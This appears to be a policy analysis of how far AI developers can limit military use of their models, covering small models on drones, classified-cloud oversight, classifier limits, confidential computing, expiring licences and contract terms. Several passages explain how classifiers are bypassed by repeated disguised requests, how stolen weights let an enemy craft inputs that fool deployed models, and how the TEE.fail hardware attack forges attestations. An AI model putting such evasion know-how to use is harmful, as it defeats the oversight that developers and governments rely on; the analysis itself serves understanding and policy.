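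By May 2025, a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters scored 61 on the same questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion parameters by Epoch AI's figure, had scored 31. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the newer model takes up about 4 GB and the older one about 900 GB. Distillation accounts for only part of the gain, since training methods had improved in general and the newer model reasons before it answers.

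Keeping a large model's weights in the cloud does not by itself keep its abilities there, because distillation requires the model's answers, which leave the data centre, but not its weights. A developer can forbid customers to train on the answers and look for accounts that collect them in bulk.

The third method, mixture of experts, divides much of a model into groups of parameters called experts. A small component chooses a few experts for each word-piece, and the processor reads only those. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each word-piece. On a laptop it wrote 40 to 60 word-pieces a second, while an older model that used all of its 70 billion parameters wrote 8 to 12. But the next word-piece may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, and the method doesn't help a model fit on a smaller computer.

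Applying the two rules to four models, on a computer that reads 273 GB per second like the large Jetson module, gives these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Used for each word-piece | Memory at 4 bits | Top speed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 GB | 68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 GB | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 59 GB | 107 |
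| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | 10, if it fitted |

Actual files are somewhat larger because some weights usually stay at more than 4 bits. Ten word-pieces a second would be fast enough for many tasks, so the module's limited memory, rather than its speed, rules out a model like Ergo.

People also combine the methods. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. A programmer published a version that stores most of the experts at about 2 bits per parameter, which reduces the model to 81 GB. This version fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory and would also fit in the large module's memory. The index score of 47 is for the uncompressed model, and the compressed version is presumably somewhat worse.

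### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one top gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its 2026 data, which combine many tests into one index, point to a similar lag. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026, which would take up about 18 GB at 4 bits per parameter, scored 145 on that index. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147. The margins of error overlap, so this ten-month lag is only a rough estimate.

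Smaller models do not necessarily trail frontier models by much longer. The distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61 percent on the science questions between eight and nine months after OpenAI's o1-mini, a frontier model, reached that level. This is only one test, and long reasoning helps a great deal on it.

The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier when they don't have to fit on a single card. Raschka put them 93 days behind in December 2026, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. The single-card limit therefore seems to add about half a year to the lag.

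These figures probably make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to have tuned them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and found that open models of all sizes trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it uses private questions or answers, and the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tests may explain some of the increase, but the best models whose weights were already public scored only 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

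The lag also depends on the skill. Perhaps the most relevant test for weapons is one in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, scores on it rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. If progress was steady, that lag amounts to about 36 percentage points, a large handicap for a machine that has to interpret images.

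Small models partly make up for their size by generating more text, which takes longer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page, Alibaba's model had the highest score of 135 open models in its size class, but it used 160 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 43 million for the median model. The delay is a minor inconvenience on a laptop, but on a drone the extra computation drains the battery, and the target may have moved by the time the answer arrives.

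Buyers don't have to wait for better chips, either. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in May 2024 and the same amount two years later, but the index score of the best model it could run rose from 10 to 47. Progress on a particular task can be more sudden. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can carry out a programming job by itself. Three laptop-sized models scored zero, and four months later two new ones scored 90 percent, about as well as the frontier models in the comparison.

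If a developer offers a new ability only through the cloud, a comparable model will probably run on a single gaming graphics card within about a year, judging by public tests. The lag would be about four months longer if small models fall as far behind on private tests as open models in general do. A limit on edge deployment keeps weapons roughly that far behind the frontier, but their ability can still rise as the frontier advances. By Epoch AI's figure, models as capable as those Amodei called too unreliable in February 2026 should fit on a single card by February 2027, and some may already exist. If he was right, weapons that use these smaller models will be unreliable too.

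The lag may not last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a theoretical argument that cheap models will converge with expensive ones in the long run on some common measures. These include tests where scores level off near the top, so cheap models eventually catch up because the expensive ones have no room left to improve. If the gap shrinks, a single supplier's refusal would matter less, and regulating an ability may require many developers to cooperate or controls to be built into the hardware.

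The gap between small local models and frontier models already hardly matters for many tasks. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared small local models with a Qwen model of 235 billion parameters on ordinary chat requests. By August 2025 the small models did at least as well on 78.2 percent of requests, up from 28 percent in April 2024. A ship's crew that wants help with a repair manual probably doesn't need a frontier model. Telling a fighter from a civilian in a poor image is much harder, and the choice of model could affect who is killed.

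### What weapons run on board today

Most weapons with autonomous functions use models far smaller than any of these. The small vision model on a Ukrainian drone is an object detector, a program that marks the things it recognises in a picture. Detectors commonly have between a few million and a hundred million parameters. By the first rule, even a large one needs only about 100 MB at 8 bits, so a very cheap computer can run it at least several times a second.

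Transformer reports that drones like the Bumblebee still have short battery lives and are less accurate than skilled people. It also quotes the New York Times, which found that no weapon with real endurance can yet "discern, identify, rank and pursue multiple categories of targets" by itself. People often stay involved because the hardware is not good enough, but in some cases the makers could end that involvement with a software change.

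According to CSIS, some drones in Ukraine carry software that lets them agree on routes and strike decisions among themselves, even without a link to their operators. That software does not have to be a language model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed features, based on public information up to 2024. The ones known to use a language model, such as Scale AI's Defense Llama, are command systems that help staff with planning and reports. None of the drones, ground vehicles or ships was listed for using a language model.

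A language model that can also process images could add some of what the New York Times found missing. A detector recognises only the kinds of object in its training examples. A commander could give a language model a description absent from its training data, such as a white pickup with a tall antenna, along with an order not to attack anything near the clinic. If the drone lost its communications link, the model could choose where to search next, or call off the attack if it detected a bus stopped beside the target. These choices are part of selecting a target, so a drone that made them by itself after launch would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

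A model with 8 billion parameters, running on the small Jetson module, would be too slow to steer a drone. It would need at least 0.8 seconds to write an answer of 20 word-pieces, plus the time to process the picture. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second covers 24 metres in 0.8 seconds. Writing 1,000 word-pieces of reasoning first would take 40 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 1.2 kilometres. A detector would still have to handle the final approach, as it does when the slower decisions come from the cloud. But with both models on board, jamming would no longer stop the drone from choosing targets.

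The language model on such a drone would be small, and in the *WARBENCH* test small models complied with the law of war far less often than the best closed models. The small models tested were not trained for combat, and better ones will follow, but for now the models that can run on a drone are the least suited to choosing its targets.

OpenAI's largest models would almost certainly not fit on a small drone's computer, so its refusal to supply edge devices makes little difference for those models. The refusal matters more for the small models that OpenAI also keeps in the cloud. OpenAI has not published the size of one of these, GPT-5.4 nano, but Epoch AI scores it at 146, about level with the Qwen model that fits on a gaming card.

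## What developers can see and stop inside classified networks

Another reason OpenAI keeps models of every size in the cloud is to check what the Pentagon does with them. It wrote in its February post that this set-up would let it verify for itself that nobody crossed its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. Claude was already running in a classified cloud at the time, but Anthropic soon told two courts that it could not see what the Pentagon did with the model.

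### What Anthropic told the courts

When Anthropic first made its case in March 2026, its main witness on what it can see and stop was Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Ramasamy declared that Anthropic's part ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. He said Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down after that. It also can't patch Claude the way other companies patch their software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one.

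Anthropic repeated the argument in April in a 96-page filing to the D.C. Circuit, Newsday reported. According to Axios, the company said it had no visibility into a model the Pentagon had deployed and no "kill switch" for it.

The California order also compares two versions of Claude. In the commercial version, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score and records it. The customer can see the scores, but Anthropic can't, and the monitor can't block anything.

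Anthropic had a strong motive to play down its control over Claude, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to disable Claude during a war. But the Pentagon knew the systems and could have contradicted Anthropic, and its lawyers in California stopped defending the accusation. They argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version before delivering it, a possibility that the D.C. Circuit later took seriously. Emil Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir how troops used Claude in the Maduro raid. If his complaint is accurate, it also fits Anthropic's account, because an executive who could read the logs would not have needed to ask.

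The order bears out part of Katrina Mulligan's criticism of Anthropic, since Claude Gov lacks the safeguard that can intervene.

### Two developers on the same company's cloud

On March 17, OpenAI announced a deal to sell its models through Amazon's cloud unit to defence and other government agencies, for classified and unclassified work. Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reports that the deal enables OpenAI to support the Pentagon under the February agreement. Anthropic had worked with Palantir and the same Amazon unit to deploy Claude for classified military use. So the two developers make opposite claims about services that run at least partly on Amazon's cloud.

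Both claims could still be true. Amazon has separate data centres for secret and top-secret work, which are run by cleared staff and not connected to the internet. An agency that uses a service there controls its own data and decides which of its people may log in. A developer can supply a model for others to run, as Anthropic did, or it can also give its own cleared staff accounts inside the network, so that they can run the classifiers and perhaps read the logs. OpenAI seems to describe something like the second arrangement.

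| What the developer can do | Ordinary commercial service | OpenAI's classified service, as OpenAI describes it | Claude in classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read requests | Yes, within its privacy terms | Perhaps, through cleared staff | No |
| Run classifiers | Yes | Yes | No, and it can't see the monitor's scores |
| Block a request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the safeguards | Within a day | Yes, but OpenAI has not said how fast | Only by supplying a new model |
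| Switch the service off | Yes | OpenAI has not said | No |

In the last two columns, the evidence for Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for OpenAI. Anthropic described a service that was already running, under oath, to an opponent that operated the systems. OpenAI described what its architecture "will" enable, one day after reaching the agreement, and nobody outside the company and the government has tested the claim. The government blacked out the contract's section on oversight. OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work at first because its safeguards were not ready, which suggests it took the problem seriously.

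With a cloud service, a developer can check some limits much more easily than others. In an update on March 2, OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. OpenAI can check this limit without reading prompts, because the limit depends on which agencies have accounts, and spokespeople for OpenAI and Amazon have said that Amazon must give notice before it opens the service to intelligence customers. But OpenAI couldn't tell from the list of accounts whether an officer elsewhere in the Pentagon was passing the model's answers to the NSA or to a drone.

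### Getting updates in and logs out

A developer can't send an update over the internet to an air-gapped network. Typically, the developer prepares a file, and someone carries it in on a disk or sends it through a device that passes data in only one direction. Security staff scan the file and test it on an isolated copy of the system. If they approve it, an operator inside the network installs it.

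The California court found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test new versions of Claude by giving them prompts that imitate real work and comparing their answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to feedback and requests.

OpenAI's classifiers should be easier to replace than a whole model, but OpenAI has not published how long a new classifier takes to reach the classified network, or whether the Pentagon can refuse it. The government can be slow to approve software even for an unclassified network. On February 9, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform, which 3 million military and civilian staff can use. It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker,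 2026).

That is nearly seven months for a new product. A new classifier for an approved system would presumably take much less time, but even a three-week delay would let anyone who had found a way around the old classifier use that method in the meantime.

Getting information out of the network is harder. A prompt about a planned strike is classified, and the model's answer very often is too. OpenAI's engineers in an ordinary office can't receive either, so they can't study the requests their classifier missed. Cleared colleagues could study them inside the network and retrain the classifier there, if they had the computers for it. They could also write an unclassified description of the problem for the engineers outside, but one such as "it misses some targeting requests" would not help much.

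### What cleared staff may see and report

OpenAI has not explained what its cleared safety researchers will be able to see. A security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they also need a work-related reason to see each piece of it. An engineer with a top-secret clearance who helps analysts use the software may have no right to read the analysts' questions about a strike. To verify that the red lines are being followed, OpenAI's staff would need access to the logs as part of their job, which the Pentagon would have to approve.

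OpenAI and Anthropic have described their cleared engineers very differently. In the Washington case, Michael argued that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, partly through these engineers. Anthropic replied that they have only the access the Pentagon gives them and work for its purposes, under its supervision. If OpenAI's staff work on the same terms, they are a weak check on the Pentagon. OpenAI may have negotiated better terms, since it was asking for oversight, while Anthropic was trying to show that it had no control.

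An employee who saw a forbidden use could not lawfully tell the press or most of the company's own staff. People with clearances sign agreements not to disclose the classified information they learn, and breaking one can be a crime. The employee could tell cleared colleagues who needed to know, or report the use through secure channels to an inspector general or a committee of Congress. A company that holds a facility clearance normally has some cleared senior managers, so the employee could inform people with the power to act.

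OpenAI could therefore discover a breach, complain privately and get it stopped without the public hearing of it. That would be a real safeguard, but outsiders couldn't tell whether this had happened or the staff had noticed nothing.

### What a classifier can infer from text

A classifier analyses the words and images that pass through the service, and perhaps details such as the account and the time. It can often distinguish a request to rank twelve buildings for an air strike from a request to summarise a maintenance manual. It may also detect whether requests come from a program or a person, because a program might send coordinates in the same format every four seconds all night.

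A classifier can't see what happens to the model's answer. Transformer quotes a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers "wouldn't be able to confirm whether a human reviewed" a decision to attack before the strike. Any review happens later, in other software or in a conversation between two officers. If the prompt includes the sentence "an officer will approve every target", the classifier can't check whether that is true.

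Timing can sometimes show that nobody reviewed an answer. If a program uses the answer in its next request a fifth of a second later, no person can have considered it first. But a person might still review the program's final output. A ten-minute gap doesn't show that anyone reviewed the answer, because an officer may just have been away from the screen.

A classifier also makes mistakes, and when forbidden requests are rare, its false alarms can far outnumber its correct flags. Suppose the service handles a million requests a day, of which ten are forbidden, and the classifier catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 10,009 requests a day, only nine of them forbidden. If a cleared employee took one minute to check each, checking them all would take 21 people working eight hours a day. If the service instead refused every flagged request, it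 would turn away about 10,000 lawful requests a day, which no military customer would tolerate for long.

These figures are invented, and a good classifier might raise far fewer false alarms. Reviewers could also save time by looking at whole accounts rather than single requests. But any such system is hard to use on military requests, because the military's lawful work often involves strikes and targets. A classifier for the public version of ChatGPT can treat a request for help with an air strike as suspicious in itself, but such a request may be routine in a combatant command.

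The contract makes breaches even harder for a classifier to detect, because its limit on directing autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules require human control. Detecting a breach would require information about which weapon was involved, what the rules required for it, and whether anyone had reviewed the decision. The Verge's source also said the classifiers would not be allowed to block an action the government considered legal, a point the published terms leave unresolved.

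OpenAI responds to such objections by saying that it doesn't rely on classifiers alone, and that its staff in the loop provide "additional assurance".

This is a fair reply to the charge that classifiers are imperfect, but a weaker one to the worry about human review, because the agreement's other layers don't supply the missing information. The contract and the law restrict what the Pentagon may do, but they don't reveal whether it complies. The staff could learn whether officers really review the targets only if the Pentagon let them watch.

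The targeting software could provide better evidence by recording who approved each target and how long that person spent on it. Anyone who could read the records would then be able to see that an approval took two seconds. But the records would belong to the Pentagon, and OpenAI has not said that it would receive them.

### How independent the verification is

OpenAI's use of the word "independently" is also questionable. The Pentagon grants the clearances OpenAI's staff need and can withdraw them. It also controls who can access the network and probably which updates can be installed. If it wanted to hide a forbidden use from OpenAI, it could run that part of the work through another company's model or leave the sensitive details out of the prompt.

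Other inspectors also depend on the people they inspect. An auditor works from a company's own books, but can still refuse to sign the accounts. OpenAI could likewise leave if it is refused access to the logs, if the contract lets it. The check would then depend on whether OpenAI notices that something is missing and is willing to give up the business.

By July, OpenAI was describing a smaller role for itself, writing in its principles for national security partnerships that it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". It offers instead to help auditors, courts and lawmakers do so, including with AI tools, and accepts that its own visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings. There is a good case for this, because an inspector general can demand records that no supplier could, including records of what happened after the model gave its answer. But an inspector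 general who has never seen a classifier's logs may not know what to ask for, and a supplier that can't see them either can't help much.

The principles would allow a later agreement under which government officials ran the classifiers and kept the logs, and OpenAI saw as little as Anthropic did. OpenAI could still accurately call that arrangement cloud-only, because the model would be in a data centre. The principles don't show that OpenAI has lost the access it described in February.

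## Technical limits on models that run on customers' hardware

Some developers let customers run frontier models outside the developer's data centres. In August 2025 Google released a version of Gemini for servers in the customer's building. Customers can run it on air-gapped networks, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*. Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers the service, names defence as one of the fields the service is intended for. Google can't monitor requests or suspend accounts on an air-gapped server, so any technical limit has to be in the hardware, the software around the model or the model itself.

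### Weights that open only inside a protected processor

A developer can encrypt the file that holds a model's weights, but the processor needs the weights in readable form to run the model. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts part of the memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who reads that part sees only encrypted data.

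The developer also has to know that it is sending the key for the weights to such a processor, and not to a program that imitates one. Chip makers provide attestation for this purpose, which usually works as follows:

1. The developer ships the encrypted weights and keeps the key.
2. When the customer's machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected memory. Changing one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
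3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The developer checks the signature to see that the chip is genuine, and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
5. If both are right, the developer sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected memory can open.

Google Cloud's *How it works* describes such a system for the version of Gemini that stays connected to Google. The model runs in protected memory and only on a single Google-certified server, and attestation confirms that nobody has altered the software. The server has six 2,800-watt power supplies, so it is meant for a machine room and no small drone could carry it. Google also sells rugged, portable computers for AI work in the field, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, but that does not mean Gemini runs on them.

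If the protection holds, the customer can't copy the weights, move them to another machine or swap in software without safeguards. But the customer can still ask the model anything the approved software allows. A processor can verify which program it is running, but it can't detect whether the answers are used in a repair shop or to operate a gun.

Confidential computing also hides the customer's work from the developer. NVIDIA, whose chips Google uses for this, advertises that customers' prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted. An army would insist on that, but it means the developer can't see what people do with the software, even though it knows exactly which software is running.

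On an air-gapped network, the fourth and fifth steps are awkward because the developer has to receive a message and reply. Someone can carry both by hand, or a key server inside the network can do the check. A local key server is more convenient, but the customer is then responsible for securing the machine that protects the key.

The protection is weakest against someone who can open the server's case. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and obtained the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could forge the message in step 3 and trick the developer into unlocking the weights on an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, do not promise protection against such physical attacks. A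 cloud company can use locks and guards to keep attackers away from its servers, but a customer who owns the server already has physical access to it.

### Classifiers that come with the model

Google's package for running Gemini on customers' premises includes an audit log and tools that detect harmful content and enforce policies, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). These mainly help customers supervise their own staff, such as an army that wants to stop a lieutenant from misusing Gemini. They would not help Google prevent misuse by the army itself.

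A developer that wanted more control could include its own classifier in the software whose fingerprint it checks, so that the weights would not unlock without the classifier. This would stop ordinary tampering. *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, lists a local model's own users among its likely attackers, because some will want to disable its filters.

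Even a classifier that nobody can remove is weaker offline. It becomes outdated, and on a small device it takes up memory the model needs. An attacker also has unlimited attempts. If the classifier blocks 99 percent of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 disguises has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. In the cloud, the developer might notice the failed attempts and suspend the account long before the hundredth, but offline only the customer can see them.

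### A 30-day licence on an offline computer

A developer can regain some control by making the key temporary. The developer signs a licence file with an end date. The protected software checks the date regularly and erases the key from memory once the date has passed. The owner of an ordinary computer can set its clock to any date, so this works only with a clock or counter that the owner can't turn back.

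In a hypothetical case, an army truck carries a computer with an encrypted model, a classifier, a log and a licence valid for days 1 to 30. The crew collects the licence at a depot and then has no connection to the developer. On day 9, in breach of the contract, the crew starts using the model to choose targets for a gun that fires without human approval. On day 12, the developer discovers a way to bypass the classifier and fixes the fault for its cloud customers.

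| Day | What the developer learns | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip is genuine and the software and classifier are the approved ones | All use, by refusing the licence |
| 29 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31, if the army asks for a renewal | Whether the software is still unaltered, and what is in the log if the army hands it over | Further use, by refusing to renew |
| 31, if nobody asks | Only that nobody has asked | Further use, as long as the clock and the protected memory have held |

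On day 29 the developer still doesn't know about the gun, and the truck is running the faulty classifier. Even if a newspaper had reported the gun on day 20, the developer could only have waited for the licence to run out. On day 31 the developer can make the new classifier a condition of renewal. It can also ask for the log, but the army may well refuse because the log is classified. If the truck never comes back, the developer can't tell whether the truck is parked, destroyed or in enemy hands.

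A shorter licence reduces the wait. If breaches come to light at random times, the developer waits an average of 15 days for a 30-day licence to expire, but only 12 hours for a one-day licence. But a truck with a one-day licence needs a link every day, and the main military reason for a local copy is that the enemy may cut the link. A licence that ran out during a battle would also disable the model in the middle of an operation, which Emil Michael accused Anthropic of being able to do. The army would therefore ask for long licences, or for the right to extend them itself in an emergency. If it could extend them whenever it liked, the developer would again have to rely on the contract.

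### What an enemy gains from a captured device

Expiring licences put pressure on customers who want to renew, but an enemy that captures the hardware does not need a renewal if it can extract the weights. This is the second danger of edge deployment, and it exists even if the customer obeys every rule.

A drone carrying model weights can come down intact in enemy territory, whereas a thief who wants weights from a data centre has to break in, physically or over a network. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011 and displayed a copy in 2014. Copying software takes much less time. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters fits on a cheap memory stick, and even Amazon Ergo would fit on a portable drive.

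An enemy with usable weights could run the model for its own purposes and weaken the model's safety training. It could also test inputs on its own copy to find ones that fool the model, and use them against every other drone that runs it. In the simulated drone defence described earlier, a crude disguise made GPT-6.1 Sol ignore most of the attackers. Someone with the weights could look for better disguises without risking any drones.

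Encryption makes it harder to extract a model from a device, but a state that has the device also has time and laboratories. NCC Group lists the stored model as a possible target and advises planners to assume that a state can combine every kind of attack in NCC Group's threat model. It also warns that a device can leak data through its power consumption, which an attacker can measure without breaking any encryption.

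One defence is to keep the decryption key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so that a crash probably erases it. The crew must then load the key before each flight, and a drone whose computer restarts in the air loses the use of its model. Military radios already let soldiers erase the keys by hand before an enemy captures the equipment. The Pentagon wants to protect the secrets in its equipment as much as a developer wants to protect its weights, so this is one restriction that both should be willing to accept.

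How much the theft would matter depends on the model. Models that fit on a small drone are most of a year behind the frontier, and anyone can download others of similar ability, so the enemy would gain little by running one. Losing a trillion-parameter model from a ship's server would be much worse. But the enemy could study even a mediocre model to learn how to fool the drones that use it.

### Leaving an ability out of training

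An enemy who gets past every protection still obtains only what is in the model's weights. Developers can therefore remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Safety training mostly teaches a model not to use what it knows, so the knowledge stays in the weights and someone can later recover it.

The best evidence for this method comes from biology. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The models did about as well on unrelated subjects as they would have without the filtering. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than other safeguards had withstood. But they could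 still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is less useful against autonomous weapons than against pathogens, where the knowledge is specialised and few customers need it. Choosing a target draws on ordinary abilities, such as telling a tank from a tractor, following a moving object and understanding an instruction about where not to go. A developer could leave out labelled pictures of military vehicles, but the model would still need most of the same skills to run a farm robot, and an army has its own pictures of tanks to train it with. The Pentagon would also have little use for a model that didn't recognise military equipment, because it wants help analysing images even when a person makes every decision to attack.

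### Google DeepMind's model for robots

In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs entirely on a robot and turns camera images and a written instruction into the robot's movements. Google DeepMind (2025) says that working without a data network is an advantage where connections are poor, and an army would value it for the same reason.

Gemini Robotics On-Device is derived from Gemma, Google's family of small models. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), it did about as well as the company's flagship robotics model at following instructions and coping with unfamiliar scenes and actions. Google ran these tests itself, on two-armed robots, but the results suggest that a robot running its model locally need not be much less capable than one that relies on a data centre.

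Google filtered the model's training data for safety. It also recommends connecting the model to a second one that judges whether an action is safe, and to low-level controls that prevent collisions and limit force. The company that builds the robot decides whether to follow this advice. If the second model runs in the cloud, it can't check actions when the robot loses its connection.

The stronger restriction on Gemini Robotics On-Device is on who can get it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device* lists the model as a private preview for trusted testers. Google released it to this selected group partly to learn about its "usage and safety profile", according to The Tech Outlook's *Google DeepMind officially introduces Gemini Robotics On-Device*.

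Choosing customers carefully avoids many of the problems with locks and licences, because Google can turn away a weapons maker without having to detect misuse. But Google has to choose correctly the first time. It lets testers retrain the model for new tasks, and says 50 to 100 demonstrations can be enough. If an arms manufacturer later bought a tester's company, it would have a robot model that is easy to adapt, and it could add the kinds of data that Google filtered out of the original training data. This approach also works only for a small number of customers, because a developer that sells to thousands can't know them all well.

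### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI has put a frontier model on a customer's computer. In January 2025, it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, and that researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model.

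Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI staff arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, then the company's most advanced reasoning model. Venado has no connection to the internet. By late August it was running o3 on a classified network, where Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) planned to use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Researchers also use Venado to simulate how damaged or ageing nuclear weapons would behave, because the United States no longer tests them.

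OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) cited the Venado installation as part of the company's work for the department, which owns the laboratories. The arrangement continued into 2026, when Los Alamos National Laboratory marked one year of the partnership and reported increased use of the models on Venado.

The Venado deployment doesn't break the February 2026 agreement, which came later and is with the Pentagon, not the Department of Energy. It also fits OpenAI's stated reason for avoiding edge devices. Venado fills dozens of eight-foot cabinets, so it is far too large to mount on a drone. Scientists use the model over a network, much as they would a cloud service. Theft is also less of a concern because the weights stay in a guarded building.

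The installation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's other reason, that running the safeguards itself lets it verify how its models are used. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor the December post explains who runs classifiers on Venado, if anyone does, or who reads the logs. OpenAI may have staff with security clearances there who do both. But the government owns the computer and controls the network, so OpenAI sees only what the laboratory allows.

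OpenAI has no general rule against putting its strongest models on computers it doesn't own. Its limit seems to depend on the kind of computer and what someone could attach to it. A Pentagon supercomputer in a guarded building would probably satisfy that limit, if OpenAI counted the building as a cloud. A server on a warship would be a harder case. The crew would reach it over a network, as the supercomputer's users would, but it would be on the same ship as the missiles.

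Los Alamos can't download newer OpenAI models, so OpenAI or a partner has to supply them. This gives OpenAI a means of control that needs no licence or special chip. If OpenAI came to object to the laboratory's work, it could decline to deliver the next model, although the laboratory could presumably keep using the one it has.

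## What the contracts forbid and who can enforce them

A contract can specify which uses are forbidden and what happens if the customer goes ahead anyway, so it is a more precise way to restrict use of a model than refusing to deliver the next one. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) noted that in March 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its Pentagon contract in full. Lawsuits have since revealed more of the terms, but large parts are still secret.

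### The known terms of four suppliers

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks. The companies include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

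The table compares the four companies that signed the first contracts in July 2025. "Text" marks published contract wording, "company" a supplier's own description, "government" a Pentagon announcement, "court" a court record and "press" a news report. Anthropic's column describes its terms before the Pentagon excluded it.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of deployment | Company: cloud only, no edge devices | Government: classified networks | Court: classified cloud, partly through contractors | Government: classified networks |
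| Rule on autonomous weapons | Text: the model may not "independently direct" them where existing rules require human control | Press: the agreement has language on them | Court: no lethal autonomous warfare | None known beyond the law |
| Control of safety settings | Company: OpenAI has full discretion | Press: Google must help adjust them | Court: Anthropic trains the model but can't change it after delivery | Not public |
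| Right to object | Press: the Pentagon won't force OpenAI to override a model's refusal | Press: no veto | Court: Anthropic could insist on its limits but not enforce them technically | Not public |
| Remedy | Company: OpenAI could terminate after a breach | Not public | Court: Anthropic could decline to supply a new model | Not public |

According to press reports from April 2026, Google's terms for classified work include some language on autonomous weapons but give Google no veto over the military's lawful decisions. They also require Google to help the government adjust the model's safety settings. If Google and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a weapon was allowed, Google could cite the weapons language, but the Pentagon would decide.

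Google's duty to help adjust safety settings may matter more in daily use. If a classifier blocks a lawful strike, OpenAI says it can decide whether to change the classifier, while Google would apparently have to help change it. Some adjustments would be harmless, such as letting an army medic ask about gunshot wounds, but Google could also have to help change a filter it had good reason to keep.

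OpenAI wrote in February that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the reports about Google are right, Google ended up with different terms on the safety stack, the layer OpenAI relies on most. The Pentagon may not have offered Google the same terms, or Google may not have wanted them. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight agreements were identical, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed between February 28 and May 1. If it had, the published clause might already be out of date.

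*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic's older contract did not have an "any lawful use" clause, that such explicit wording is unusual in defence contracts, and that the Pentagon asked for it later. It was unclear at the time how much of Anthropic's protection came from the contract. Judge Lin answered this for weapons in August, when she found that the ban on lethal autonomous warfare existed only as a contract term.

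### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

The clause OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It also provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". OpenAI's red line on directing autonomous weapons has no such condition.

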